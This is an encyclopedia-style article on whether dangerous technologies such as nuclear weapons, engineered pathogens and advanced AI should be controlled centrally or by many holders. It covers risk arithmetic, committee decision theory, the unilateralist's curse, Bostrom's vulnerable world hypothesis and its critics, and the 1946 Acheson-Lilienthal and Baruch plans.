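# Centralized and decentralized control of dangerous technologies

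## Who should hold a dangerous technology, and how the holder can fail

A few technologies could let a small group kill millions of people. Nuclear weapons already can, engineered germs may, and governments have begun to ask whether the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems could too. Most of these technologies are dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can help or harm people. For example, a laboratory that can repair a gene can also damage one. Governments therefore seldom want to abolish these technologies and instead have to decide who may develop, keep and use them.

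Centralized control gives that decision to one body, such as a world authority, a state, an agency or a company that dominates its field. This body, the centre, holds, licenses or polices the technology on everyone else's behalf. Under decentralized control, many independent bodies decide, and none can overrule all the others. Supporters of a centre argue that fewer holders mean fewer chances for a murderer or a careless technician to cause harm. Opponents, among them Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, reply that the danger often comes from the centre. Both sides are making claims about how often holders fail and how badly, and simple mathematics shows what each has to believe.

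### Deciding, holding and watching

Few real arrangements are fully centralized or fully decentralized. SESMAD, a research database on forests, fisheries and other shared resources, rates centralization on a scale from highly decentralized to highly centralized, depending on whether a national government, a regional body or someone more local holds most of the authority.

A single grade can still mislead, because control has three parts that different parties can hold: deciding what may be done, physically holding the technology, and watching the holder. Control of the virus that causes smallpox, a disease that killed up to 30% of the people who caught it, is divided in this way. The member states of the World Health Organization decide the fate of the last stocks. According to WHO, they resolved in 1996 to destroy the stocks in June 1999, and have since allowed a temporary retention for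 research. Two laboratories hold the virus, one in Atlanta and one at Koltsovo in Siberia. WHO also inspects the holders. The encyclopedia article *Smallpox* records that WHO inspectors visited Koltsovo in June 1995 and found it an acceptable store. Custody is about as concentrated as it could be without a single keeper, while the decision belongs to nearly two hundred governments. The two governments that own the freezers have the practical advantage, because the others cannot carry out a vote for destruction themselves.

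A centre can add risk of its own by misjudging the danger, using its power against people, making the dangerous thing itself, or letting it leak or go off by accident. When a centre misjudges, everyone under it acts on the mistake. Soviet planners collectivized farming because they believed that coordination by a single authority would more than make up for weaker incentives, as *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) describes. Millions died in the famine that followed. A centre can also abuse its power. An agency with a remote switch for shutting down dangerous computers could use it against a newspaper, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists suppressed dissent and corporate capture of regulators among the risks of centralizing control over computing. The US government made the dangerous thing itself when it built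 the first atomic bombs. Centres can also lose track of what they hold. In 2014 scientists at the US National Institutes of Health found vials labelled as smallpox in an old freezer, according to Popular Science's *Smallpox Discovered In An Old Lab Freezer*. Six of them contained the virus's DNA, decades after laboratories outside the two official stores had agreed to give up their samples.

### The arithmetic of many holders

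The case for fewer holders is also clearest for loss, because each holder adds its own chance of an accident. By late 1978 a WHO search had identified 76 laboratories that kept smallpox virus, according to the campaign group Third World Network. That August, a medical photographer who worked above one of them, at the University of Birmingham in England, caught the disease and died. In *Evaluation of smallpox vaccination policy*, Arita and Breman (1979) called the stocks in the dozen or so remaining laboratories a real danger to eradication, and reported efforts to reduce the number of laboratories to four or fewer by 1980.

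The total is easy to work out if the holders are alike and independent. Suppose there are N of them and each has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in any year. One holder gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, and all of them do with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N,

which is close to N × p as long as that product is small. A thousand holders with a chance of 1 in 100,000 each produce a risk of about 1% a year. Over 50 years the exponent becomes 50,000 and the risk about 39%. No single holder looks alarming, since each would on average go 100,000 years without an incident.

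Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same formula to ask how long a civilization lasts once many of its members can end it. The median survival time is about 0.7/(N × p) years, or 70 years for the thousand holders above. As a rough guide to how large N might become, Sotos counted the people who had authored at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000. If each of them one day had the means to end civilization and a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, the median survival time would be under four years. The technique in question does not exist, and most geneticists could not deliver a plague even if it did, so this is not a forecast. But it shows that a tiny p gives little reassurance when N is large, and Sotos's p covers ineptitude and unsafe design as well as malice. For nuclear weapons,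 Sotos put N at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, since knowing how a bomb works does not give someone an arsenal. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) points out that biotechnology does not need the heavy industry that nuclear weapons do, and software that makes it easier to use would raise N further.

If one centre replaces the thousand holders, let q be its yearly chance of an equally bad failure. At q = 1% the centre is no safer than the thousand holders, and the 50-year risk is again about 39%. The break-even point is roughly q = Np, and the centre is safer only if q is below it.

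The break-even point depends heavily on how easy the technology is to obtain. With a million holders at the same 1 in 100,000, catastrophe within the year is nearly certain, and even a very bad centre would be an improvement. This is the case addressed by Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some level of technology makes devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. With ten holders the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, and few governments could credibly promise to do better. A real centre also never stops every other holder. If it stops nine in ten of the thousand, the remaining hundred still add 0.1% a year, so the centre lowers the total risk only if its own yearly risk of failure is under 0.9%. Nobody has measured p or q for a catastrophe that has never happened, and much of the disagreement over centralization is about these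 two numbers.

### What the formula leaves out

Some holders are more dangerous than others. Adding one person with a 10% yearly chance of causing disaster to the thousand careful holders raises the risk from 1% to about 11%. Sotos considers the extreme case, in which somebody acquires the technology in order to use it and the other holders hardly matter. Keeping out a few of the worst holders can therefore reduce the risk more than halving the number of ordinary ones, and screening people takes much less power than a monopoly does.

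A failure by a state with thousands of warheads can also do far more damage than one leaking vial in a laboratory. If the centre's failure would kill a hundred times as many people as a single holder's, central control leads to fewer expected deaths only if q is below Np/100, which is 1 in 10,000 a year in the example.

Sah compares a society to a fortune in the hands of investment managers of varying skill. Dividing the money among many managers gives the same average return as using one, but with much smaller swings. Large swings are harmful because a society that falls below some threshold may take many years to recover, so one bad dictator can do harm that good successors inherit. Centralization also makes the quality of those successors less predictable. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that managerial quality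 varies more over time where fewer people make the appointments, since each good or bad appointer affects many posts. Spreading authority protects people only if each holder's failure stays local, as it does with a bad farm policy. With a contagious germ, one failure among many holders reaches everybody.

The formula's least realistic assumption is that holders fail independently. Many holders can make the same mistake at once because they share a source, a rule or a superior, which is called correlated error. If all thousand holders follow one faulty manual, the yearly chance of any failure falls towards p, but when a failure does happen, it happens in a thousand places. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives the current example of a government that standardizes on one AI agent, which makes the agent easier to test and control but exposes every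 department to any flaw in it. The agent becomes a single point of failure, a part whose breakdown brings down the whole system. Remote shutdown switches can also be single points of failure, since whoever breaks into the switch controls everything connected to it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes common-mode failures, in which several services share a weakness, from cascades, in which one service's failure causes the next to fail. Using separate suppliers helps against a shared weakness but does little to stop a cascade, which calls for the ability to cut connections between services. The paper also concludes that neither concentrated nor widely spread power over AI is "automatically safe".

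### One judge, two judges, many judges

Many of the worst failures are errors of judgement, in which somebody considers an experiment, a weapon or a policy and wrongly approves it. The discussion so far has instead treated a holder as something like a machine that breaks down at a fixed rate. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, asked how errors of judgement add up under different ways of organizing decision makers. In what they call a polyarchy, several decision makers can each undertake a project on their own. In a hierarchy, a project has to pass one level and then the next. The two arrangements produce different results even with the same fallible people.

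Suppose two judges each independently approve a good project with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3. In a hierarchy, where both must approve, a good project passes 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and a bad one 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. In a polyarchy, where either approval is enough, a project fails only when both judges reject it, so a good one passes 96% of the time and a bad one 51%. The hierarchy therefore rejects more good projects but approves fewer bad ones.

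Which arrangement is better depends on the stakes. They differ only on projects that split the judges, which the polyarchy accepts and the hierarchy refuses. In this example, the judges split on 32% of good projects and 42% of bad ones. If good and bad projects are equally common and the gain from a good one equals the loss from a bad one, the hierarchy does better, because a project that splits the judges is more likely to be bad than good. In the 1985 version of the paper, Sah and Stiglitz show that in this balanced case the polyarchy does better only if judges reject good projects more often than they accept bad ones.

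Dangerous technologies are far from the balanced case, because a bad project can do much more harm than a good one does good. The table extends the example to larger panels. Its last two columns give the expected result when the judges consider one good and one bad project, counting a good project that goes ahead as 1.

| Rule for approval | Good projects passed | Bad projects passed | Result if a bad project costs 1 | Result if a bad project costs 10 |
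|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two judges | 96% | 51% | +0.45 | −4.14 |
| One judge alone | 80% | 30% | +0.50 | −2.20 |
| Both of two judges | 64% | 9% | +0.55 | −0.26 |
| Two of three judges | 90% | 22% | +0.68 | −1.26 |
| Four of five judges | 74% | 3% | +0.71 | +0.43 |

When a bad project loses ten times what a good one gains, banning every project, which yields zero, beats every rule except requiring four votes out of five. Requiring two votes out of three passes more good projects and fewer bad ones than a single judge does. Sah derives the best voting rule for a committee of any size and finds that committees should require more approvals when the projects on offer are worse. According to *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), enough judges in a suitable arrangement could decide perfectly, however fallible each of them is, provided that their verdicts are better than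 random, but cost prevents this.

These results depend on the judges making independent mistakes. If they always err together, both arrangements pass 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, the same as a single judge. Even a correlation of 0.5 between their verdicts lets a bad project past both judges 19.5% of the time, compared with 9% when they err independently. Official hierarchies are prone to this problem because a junior reviewer who knows what the director wants is unlikely to judge independently.

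The table also shows that strict control does not require a single ruler, though people often confuse the two. Sah and Stiglitz show that independent units, each with a veto, select exactly the same projects as a hierarchy in which every level must approve. A single ruler, which corresponds to the second row, approves more than three times as many bad projects as two bodies that can block each other. Vetoes require the units to tell one another what they have refused, and they work only if nobody can go ahead without the consent of each veto holder. A vault that needs two keys meets that condition, but two laboratories that can each grow the germ do not.

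One of Sah and Stiglitz's results favours the polyarchy. Judges should be stricter when they know that nobody will check their work, and when the model let them be, the polyarchy did better in an example where bad projects outnumbered good ones. But gains and losses were equal in that example, and each firm bore the losses from its own mistakes. People have much less reason to be careful when their mistakes would mostly harm strangers.

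### The unilateralist's curse

Even people who care only about the common good are prone to mistakes when any one of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty nations that could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen study the idea and decline, but the twentieth thinks the benefits exceed the harms and goes ahead. The nation that acts is the one with the highest estimate of the net benefit, which is also the one most likely to have overestimated it.

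In their model, each agent's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. If the action is harmful, with a true value one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single agent has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one of N agents makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for N holders, except that p is now the chance of an honest mistake rather than an accident. The chance is about one half with four agents and 97% with twenty. Adding people normally improves a group's average estimate, but that doesn't help here because any one agent can act alone.

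Bostrom and his co-authors give Australia's rabbits as a real example. Many people could have introduced them. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, expecting little harm. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

Several remedies do not require a ruler. Agents can share their evidence, vote, or demand a wider margin before acting, on the reasoning that an agent who is alone in favour is probably wrong. In the example above, with five agents, the chance that the harmful action goes ahead is 58% if anyone may act, 16% if one designated person decides, and 3% if a majority must agree. Vetoes create the opposite form of the curse, because the most pessimistic member can block something good, just as any permanent member of the UN Security Council can block almost any resolution.

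Critics have challenged both the logic of the unilateralist's curse and the history behind it. One online reply, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, objects to treating the curse as a flaw in collective action that affects agents of every kind. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational agents would correct for it, but doubt that real people can. Another reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes the original paper's concession that mavericks began much of what people now recognize as progress. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among colleagues with the same clearance. The historical point is strong for ideas, inventions and leaks, where a society can usually live with a mistake. It is much weaker for a released germ, because nobody can take the germ back and no number of earlier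 successes makes up for it.

Deferring to the law is the simplest remedy, and it often works within one country. It fails between countries because, as Bostrom and his co-authors point out, if everyone obeys their own national law, the decision is left to whichever nation most favors the idea.

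## Bostrom's argument for worldwide surveillance and the replies to it

Restricting a technology to a few people works only while it is hard to get. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if almost anyone could destroy a city. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do some harm or have mixed results, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. A ball can't be put back once it is drawn. Bostrom credits luck rather than careful policy for the fact that humanity has not yet drawn a black ball.

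In Bostrom's main example, an atomic bomb can be made from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. A real one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. The physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1933 thought of the nuclear chain reaction on which atomic bombs depend, could not have kept such a discovery secret for long. To persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea. A ban on nuclear physics would have led the banned researchers to guess at the reason, and scientists abroad would have found the method anyway. Once bombs began destroying cities, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people on the spot for owning the materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, civil wars continue until nobody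 is able to build a bomb.

Bostrom generalizes from this story to the vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilization sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. The world is now in this condition, which has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely. Many people act for money, power or convenience, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

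Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. As a share of humanity, 15% is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the influenza pandemic of 1918. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he expects that even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent losses on this scale. He regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

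### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Type | Who causes the devastation | Example | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Responsible people, by accident | A physics experiment converts the planet into an exotic form of matter | More caution before the first trial |
| 1 | Any individual or small group that wants to | Easy nuclear bombs | Preventive policing |
| 2a | A few powerful actors, usually states, with strong reasons to attack | A nuclear first strike that the attacker would survive | Global governance |
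| 2b | Very many people, each doing slight damage for ordinary reasons | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |

Type 1 depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how much it can destroy. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a germ that kills billions, civilization would probably last only a few years, because only one such group would have to succeed. Type 2a can arise even if only governments have the weapons. Bostrom points out that submarines carrying nuclear missiles made the Cold War safer, because neither side could hope to destroy them all in a first strike. A technology that made submarines easy to find would have tempted both sides to shoot first. Type 0 would result from a miscalculation, even if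 everyone cooperated. American scientists miscalculated on a smaller scale in the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954.

### Why lesser measures fall short

Bostrom considers restricting technology and changing people's motives before he turns to policing and world governance. Stopping technological development would require ending inventive work nearly everywhere, and he regards the resulting stagnation as a catastrophe in itself. Selective restraint is more promising, and he supports differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For instance, fewer people would work on cheap laser methods of enriching uranium, and more would work on detecting disease outbreaks. This gains time, but it gives no lasting protection if destruction stays easier than defence.

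Changing people's motives would do little against type 1 vulnerabilities. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people or all eight billion. That range covers about four powers of ten, and halving the number of attackers offsets only 0.3 of one power. If the weapon is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range on a logarithmic scale, halving the number of attackers makes a difference in about 0.3/4, or 8%, of cases.

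For type 2b, he imagines an act that earns each person who does it some fraction of a year's income but devastates civilization if half of humanity does it. He suspects that a gain of under 1% would tempt half the population. Even if people became twice as altruistic and required 2%, this would help only when the gain lay between the two figures. Motives matter more in type 2a, where friendlier attitudes in two or three governments could prevent a war.

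Each targeted restriction leaves a gap. Censoring a discovery does not stop others from making it again, and controls on materials are useless when the ingredients are as common as glass and batteries. Punishment does not deter someone who is ready to die, and one state's caution does not restrain its rivals. Bostrom concludes that general protection requires policing that can stop nearly anyone who prepares an act of mass destruction, and global institutions that can compel states to cooperate. Some dangers call for both. If a single release of a germ could kill billions, one country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others, even if it were otherwise well governed.

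### The High-tech Panopticon

To illustrate such policing, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones facing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. When the software detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station reviews the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. The software blurs intimate body parts, and monitoring the officers is meant to prevent abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the ways a government could use the system. In a milder version he mentions, only people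 on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags.

Bostrom does not estimate what the system would cost today. He calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that would be about $1.1 trillion. This was closer to 1.2% of GDP at market exchange rates, and is under 1% only after adjusting for price differences between countries. The discrepancy hardly matters, since he expects savings on crime to cover the cost at that price.

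Reliability is a much harder requirement. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which in a world of eight billion means at least 8,000 people. If 8,000 people attempted an attack and the system caught 99% of them, 80 would get through. Civilization might survive the loss of 80 cities, but even one attacker getting through would be too many if the weapon were a germ that kills billions. To keep the chance that any of the 8,000 succeeds below 1%, the system could miss no more than about one in 800,000. False alarms at a daily rate of just one per million people would also give the officers 8,000 innocent people to investigate each day.

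In *The Adaptability Dividend* (2025), the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that mass surveillance failed to prevent terrorist attacks from Boston to Paris. Those programmes were far less intrusive than a camera around every person's neck, so their failures do not prove that the Panopticon would fail. But the institute's preferred measures, such as early warning and spare capacity in critical infrastructure, have the advantage of not depending on catching every attacker.

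### What Bostrom claims, and why he would build early

Bostrom argues that surveillance and global governance would protect against many vulnerabilities, which is a reason in their favour. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh the harms, although critics often treat the Panopticon as his recommendation. He discusses the harms only briefly because he considers them well known. He notes that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and intolerant majorities could use it against people with unpopular beliefs. A world government would be a single point of failure, because a harmful ideology or interest group that captured it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. He concedes in a note that either remedy could make civilization more vulnerable, for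 instance if rulers with total surveillance made more foolish decisions about risky technology.

Under Bostrom's hypothesis, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose safety measures on everyone else in an emergency, even if its power were not legitimate. He grants that legitimacy may be attractive for other reasons.

The most contentious part of the paper concerns when to build the surveillance system. Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball comes into view, because the system would take years to build and governments failed for decades to get rid of nuclear weapons although all sides accepted the danger. A dangerous discovery might allow only hours or days to respond, if a laboratory published a result one week and a blogger explained the next how to turn it into a weapon. He suggests that states could therefore build the capacity in advance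 and leave it mostly unused. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which carries a risk even if nobody intends to abuse the system. But he thinks a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis.

Building a surveillance system early creates a risk of abuse as soon as the system is ready, but it helps only if somebody draws a black ball that surveillance can stop. As with any centralized control, the risk it adds has to stay below the risk it removes, which is a strict limit if such balls are rare.

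### Tabarrok's case for faster invention

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), the writer Maxwell Tabarrok accepts that black balls may exist but argues that free and rapid invention is still the better protection, because some balls are antidotes to others. Vaccines, better masks or genetic improvements to the immune system could protect people from an engineered germ without any policing, and he thinks every dangerous technology almost certainly has at least one antidote.

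Tabarrok's simplest case is an urn that holds only a black ball and its antidote. A civilization that draws one ball at a time has an even chance of drawing the black one first, while one that draws both at once is safe. He concludes that the danger falls when many people invent at the same time. This is correct, but the size of the effect depends on the size of the urn. If the urn holds 100 balls, including the black ball and its antidote, drawing two at a time lowers the chance that the black ball comes first from 50% to 49.5%. Drawing ten at a time lowers it only to about 45%, because the two balls rarely come out together.

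Faster invention could help more if society can survive for a while after a black ball appears, because it shortens the wait for a defence. With a 10% chance of disaster in each year of waiting, a ten-year wait has a 65% chance of ending in disaster and a five-year wait 41%. Online critics of the essay replied that a defence must also be deployed. Billions of people may need a vaccine or a mask, perhaps repeatedly, while an attack has to succeed only once in one place. Faster research does not automatically speed up factories and clinics. One critic conceded that far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one.

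Tabarrok and Bostrom also mean different things by a dangerous technology. Bostrom's black ball is a technology that devastates civilization by default, so a germ that masks and vaccines would stop in time is not one. Tabarrok's antidotes are therefore mainly a reason to doubt Bostrom's hypothesis. They do not show that a society facing a black ball could manage without policing.

The record of past inventions gives Bostrom only limited support. Tabarrok estimates that people have made between 220 million and a billion inventions without a catastrophe. On the higher figure, a 0.007% risk of catastrophe for every 100,000 inventions would have given about an even chance of avoiding one. If invention grew to three billion a year by 2200, the same risk would leave a 12% chance of surviving a single year. Tabarrok offers this as a bound on the danger, not a forecast, but it shows that a long safe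 history can be compatible with great danger once invention speeds up.

His objection to selective restraint is stronger. He argues that regulators who cannot tell civilization-destroying technologies from beneficial ones will also delay antidotes, and that law-abiding people will obey the rules before others do. In his example, if governments banned laser enrichment of uranium, companies such as GE and Hitachi would give up a way to fuel power stations, while North Korea would carry on.

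### How a world state would keep its power

A world government could guard against black balls for centuries only if it stayed in power. Tabarrok expects at least 15% of people to resent and resist a government as intrusive as the Panopticon requires, and he warns that executing dissenters could itself become a catastrophe. The government would also have a motive to freeze technology far beyond what safety required, because new industries create rivals to those in power, as merchants and industrialists became rivals to Europe's feudal landholders. It would also want better weapons than anyone else, and Bostrom himself suggests that a global institution might keep nuclear weapons as a buffer against states that tried to rearm. Producing and abusing such weapons would add to the risks the government was meant to reduce.

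In support, Tabarrok observes that states caused the human-made events that came closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population, and he estimates that probably more than 100 million people died under the Soviet Union and Communist China. These cases show how much harm a central authority can do, but they are weaker evidence of how it compares with armed individuals, because no individual in those centuries had the means to kill millions. Some of the deaths also came from wars between states, which a world government might prevent.

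Tabarrok's other main point is that a government with the power to solve a problem may lack the will to do so. Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make the problem of a safe first strike trivial to solve, since the authority could forbid all states to attack. Tabarrok answers that few states tax carbon or charge drivers for congestion, although they could, and that most subsidize farming and fossil fuels despite the damage. Small organized groups get their way on such policies because each member gains a lot while everybody else loses a little. The comparison is weaker for the worst dangers, since rulers would die in a plague too, but it fits risks that fall mostly on other people or on later generations.

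The online critics also complained that Tabarrok presents the Panopticon as Bostrom's plan. They are mostly right, but the paper's policy summary helps explain the misreading. Bostrom writes there that a general defence against weapons anyone could make "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some scenarios before the invention appears. The two disagree less about practical steps than the dispute suggests. Tabarrok accepts that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons and could reduce other risks. Bostrom would also begin with partial measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories and stricter checks on the customers of biotechnology suppliers.

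Surveillance might also create some of the enemies it is supposed to catch. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian repression turns some people against humanity itself. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. His main illustration is fictional, so the effect remains a hypothesis. Bostrom's reasoning also suggests that it would be modest: if halving the apocalyptic residual cuts type-1 risk by 5% or 10%, doubling it should raise the risk by a similar amount. Ćirković would prefer to map possible technologies in advance and avoid developing the black balls. However, a map accurate enough to steer researchers away from them would also help attackers find them.

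### Caplan on a tyranny without an end

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan questions whether a totalitarian world government would end as quickly as the worst tyrannies of the twentieth century did. In highlights he posted on the economics website Econlib (2005), he notes that Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies, while the Soviet Union and China became less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. To last, a regime therefore has to produce successors who share the founder's beliefs, which is difficult while free countries exist. A totalitarian state must let its future leaders learn from abroad or fall behind its rivals, and what they learn weakens their commitment. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with and no foreign army to fear. Caplan also worries about technologies that would make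 succession easier, and about governments that use genetic screening to breed obedience.

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25% if it falls to one. He admits that these are guesses and gives them to make the disagreement precise. The gap between 0.1% and 25% probably exaggerates the danger of countries uniting by consent, because a tyrant who conquered the world would also reduce the number of countries to one.

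The 25% figure alone does not show that a world government would be the more dangerous choice. Spread evenly over a thousand years, it comes to about 1 in 3,500 a year. If black balls that only a world government could stop were more likely than that, and the two outcomes were equally bad, uniting would be safer. Caplan might reject the second condition, since he suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism could be worse than extinction.

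He also warned that exaggerated fears of doom could become an excuse for a world government, though he added on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on an effective altruism forum, likewise ranks the problem below the most pressing ones, because a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, and several of the steps are unlikely.

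### Nielsen's middle position

Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute, a research organization, takes the hypothesis seriously but does not accept that the remedy must look like the Panopticon. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the idea that such catastrophic capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear. He thinks many technology enthusiasts assume the friendly version without arguing for it.

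To show how a vulnerable world could look safe, Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium, each grain under a thin inert coating. Nobody there would have seen a fire, and the idea would seem absurd until chemists understood magnesium. After that, anyone with a little oxygen and a strong spark could start a blaze that spread from grain to grain, because burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. The inhabitants could not have learned of this danger from their safe history. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry.

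He proposes that researchers try to design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and suppress catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberty, privacy and scientific freedom at least as good as people have now. By "provably" he means mathematical proof where possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He offers no design, but he is optimistic because so little effort has gone into the problem. Most surveillance systems have little outside oversight, rarely divide the work among parties with different motives, and face no effective competition. He remarks that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most of its targets, yet seems to do much less harm. He acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because Apple has no power of life and death over him, whereas a system that stops plots must be able to use force.

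Bostrom's suggestion of "structured transparency" is a start on such a design. The system would run only with the permission of several independent parties, and each decision maker would see only the information they needed. If there were five such parties and each independently erred one time in ten, requiring all five to agree would block 41% of necessary searches. Requiring any three to agree would let through 99% of necessary searches and less than 1% of abusive ones. But the parties' independence would be hard to ensure if the government could watch all five of them through their own tags.

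## Nuclear weapons: the world monopoly that was refused and the national arsenals that followed

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand the dangerous parts of nuclear energy to a world authority. The offer failed, weapons stayed under national control, and nine governments now have them. There is therefore a detailed design for a world monopoly on nuclear weapons, and eighty years of evidence about how national governments look after their arsenals.

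### Ownership as an alarm

The design came from five consultants who advised a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chaired the consultants. Their best-known scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory. The consultants first considered a treaty banning the bomb, enforced by inspectors. After seven weeks, they concluded unanimously in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) that inspection alone would fail.

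Their main reason was that making reactor fuel and making bombs involve nearly the same steps. Both require mining uranium, then either enriching it or using it in a reactor to make plutonium, so an inspector who finds a working plant learns little about its owner's intentions. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers, would need 300 inspectors. They doubted that good scientists would take such a dreary job, and thought that inspectors who did no research would soon fail to recognize new kinds of plant. They also expected governments to suspect one another of cheating, which would give each a reason to cheat.

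They proposed instead an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant able to make bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still run small research reactors, make radioactive isotopes for medicine and, under light supervision, generate power with fuel leased from the authority. The monopoly would make cheating much easier to spot. Since nobody else could lawfully open a uranium mine or build a plutonium reactor, the existence of one would be a "red light", whatever its stated purpose. The plan depended on uranium being indispensable and rich deposits being few. The consultants admitted that the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy came from clay or iron, as it nearly does in Bostrom's "easy nukes" story.

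The plan also provided for the authority's collapse. The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance", with at most a token UN guard. A government that seized the plants on its own territory would know that its rivals could do the same on theirs. The plan centralized ownership but dispersed possession, so that the authority would not be a single point of failure. But it would also put bomb-making plants in countries that had none.

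Two of the plan's technical judgements turned out badly. The consultants relied partly on "denaturing", mixing uranium or plutonium with another isotope so that it would run a reactor but not readily explode. They conceded that a skilled country could reverse the process. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the idea highly speculative and say that it has not worked out in practice. The consultants also wrote that nobody could sustain the sun's fusion reactions on earth for the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb six years later. This second mistake need not have wrecked the plan, because a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to ignite it and therefore still needs uranium. But a world authority would have started with both errors, even though the consultants were some of the best-informed people in the world.

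### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and rewrote parts of it. His speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. Baruch also wanted the five great powers to give up their Security Council veto on atomic matters, so that none could block a penalty against itself. He argued that there was no time for long debates, because a government might have a bomb within 12 months of seizing one of the authority's plants.

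Baruch's version also returned more of the mining and refining to private industry, and it began with a survey of uranium deposits. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the survey would have revealed Soviet secrets while the United States gave up little. The Americans would stop making bombs and dispose of their existing ones only after the control system was working.

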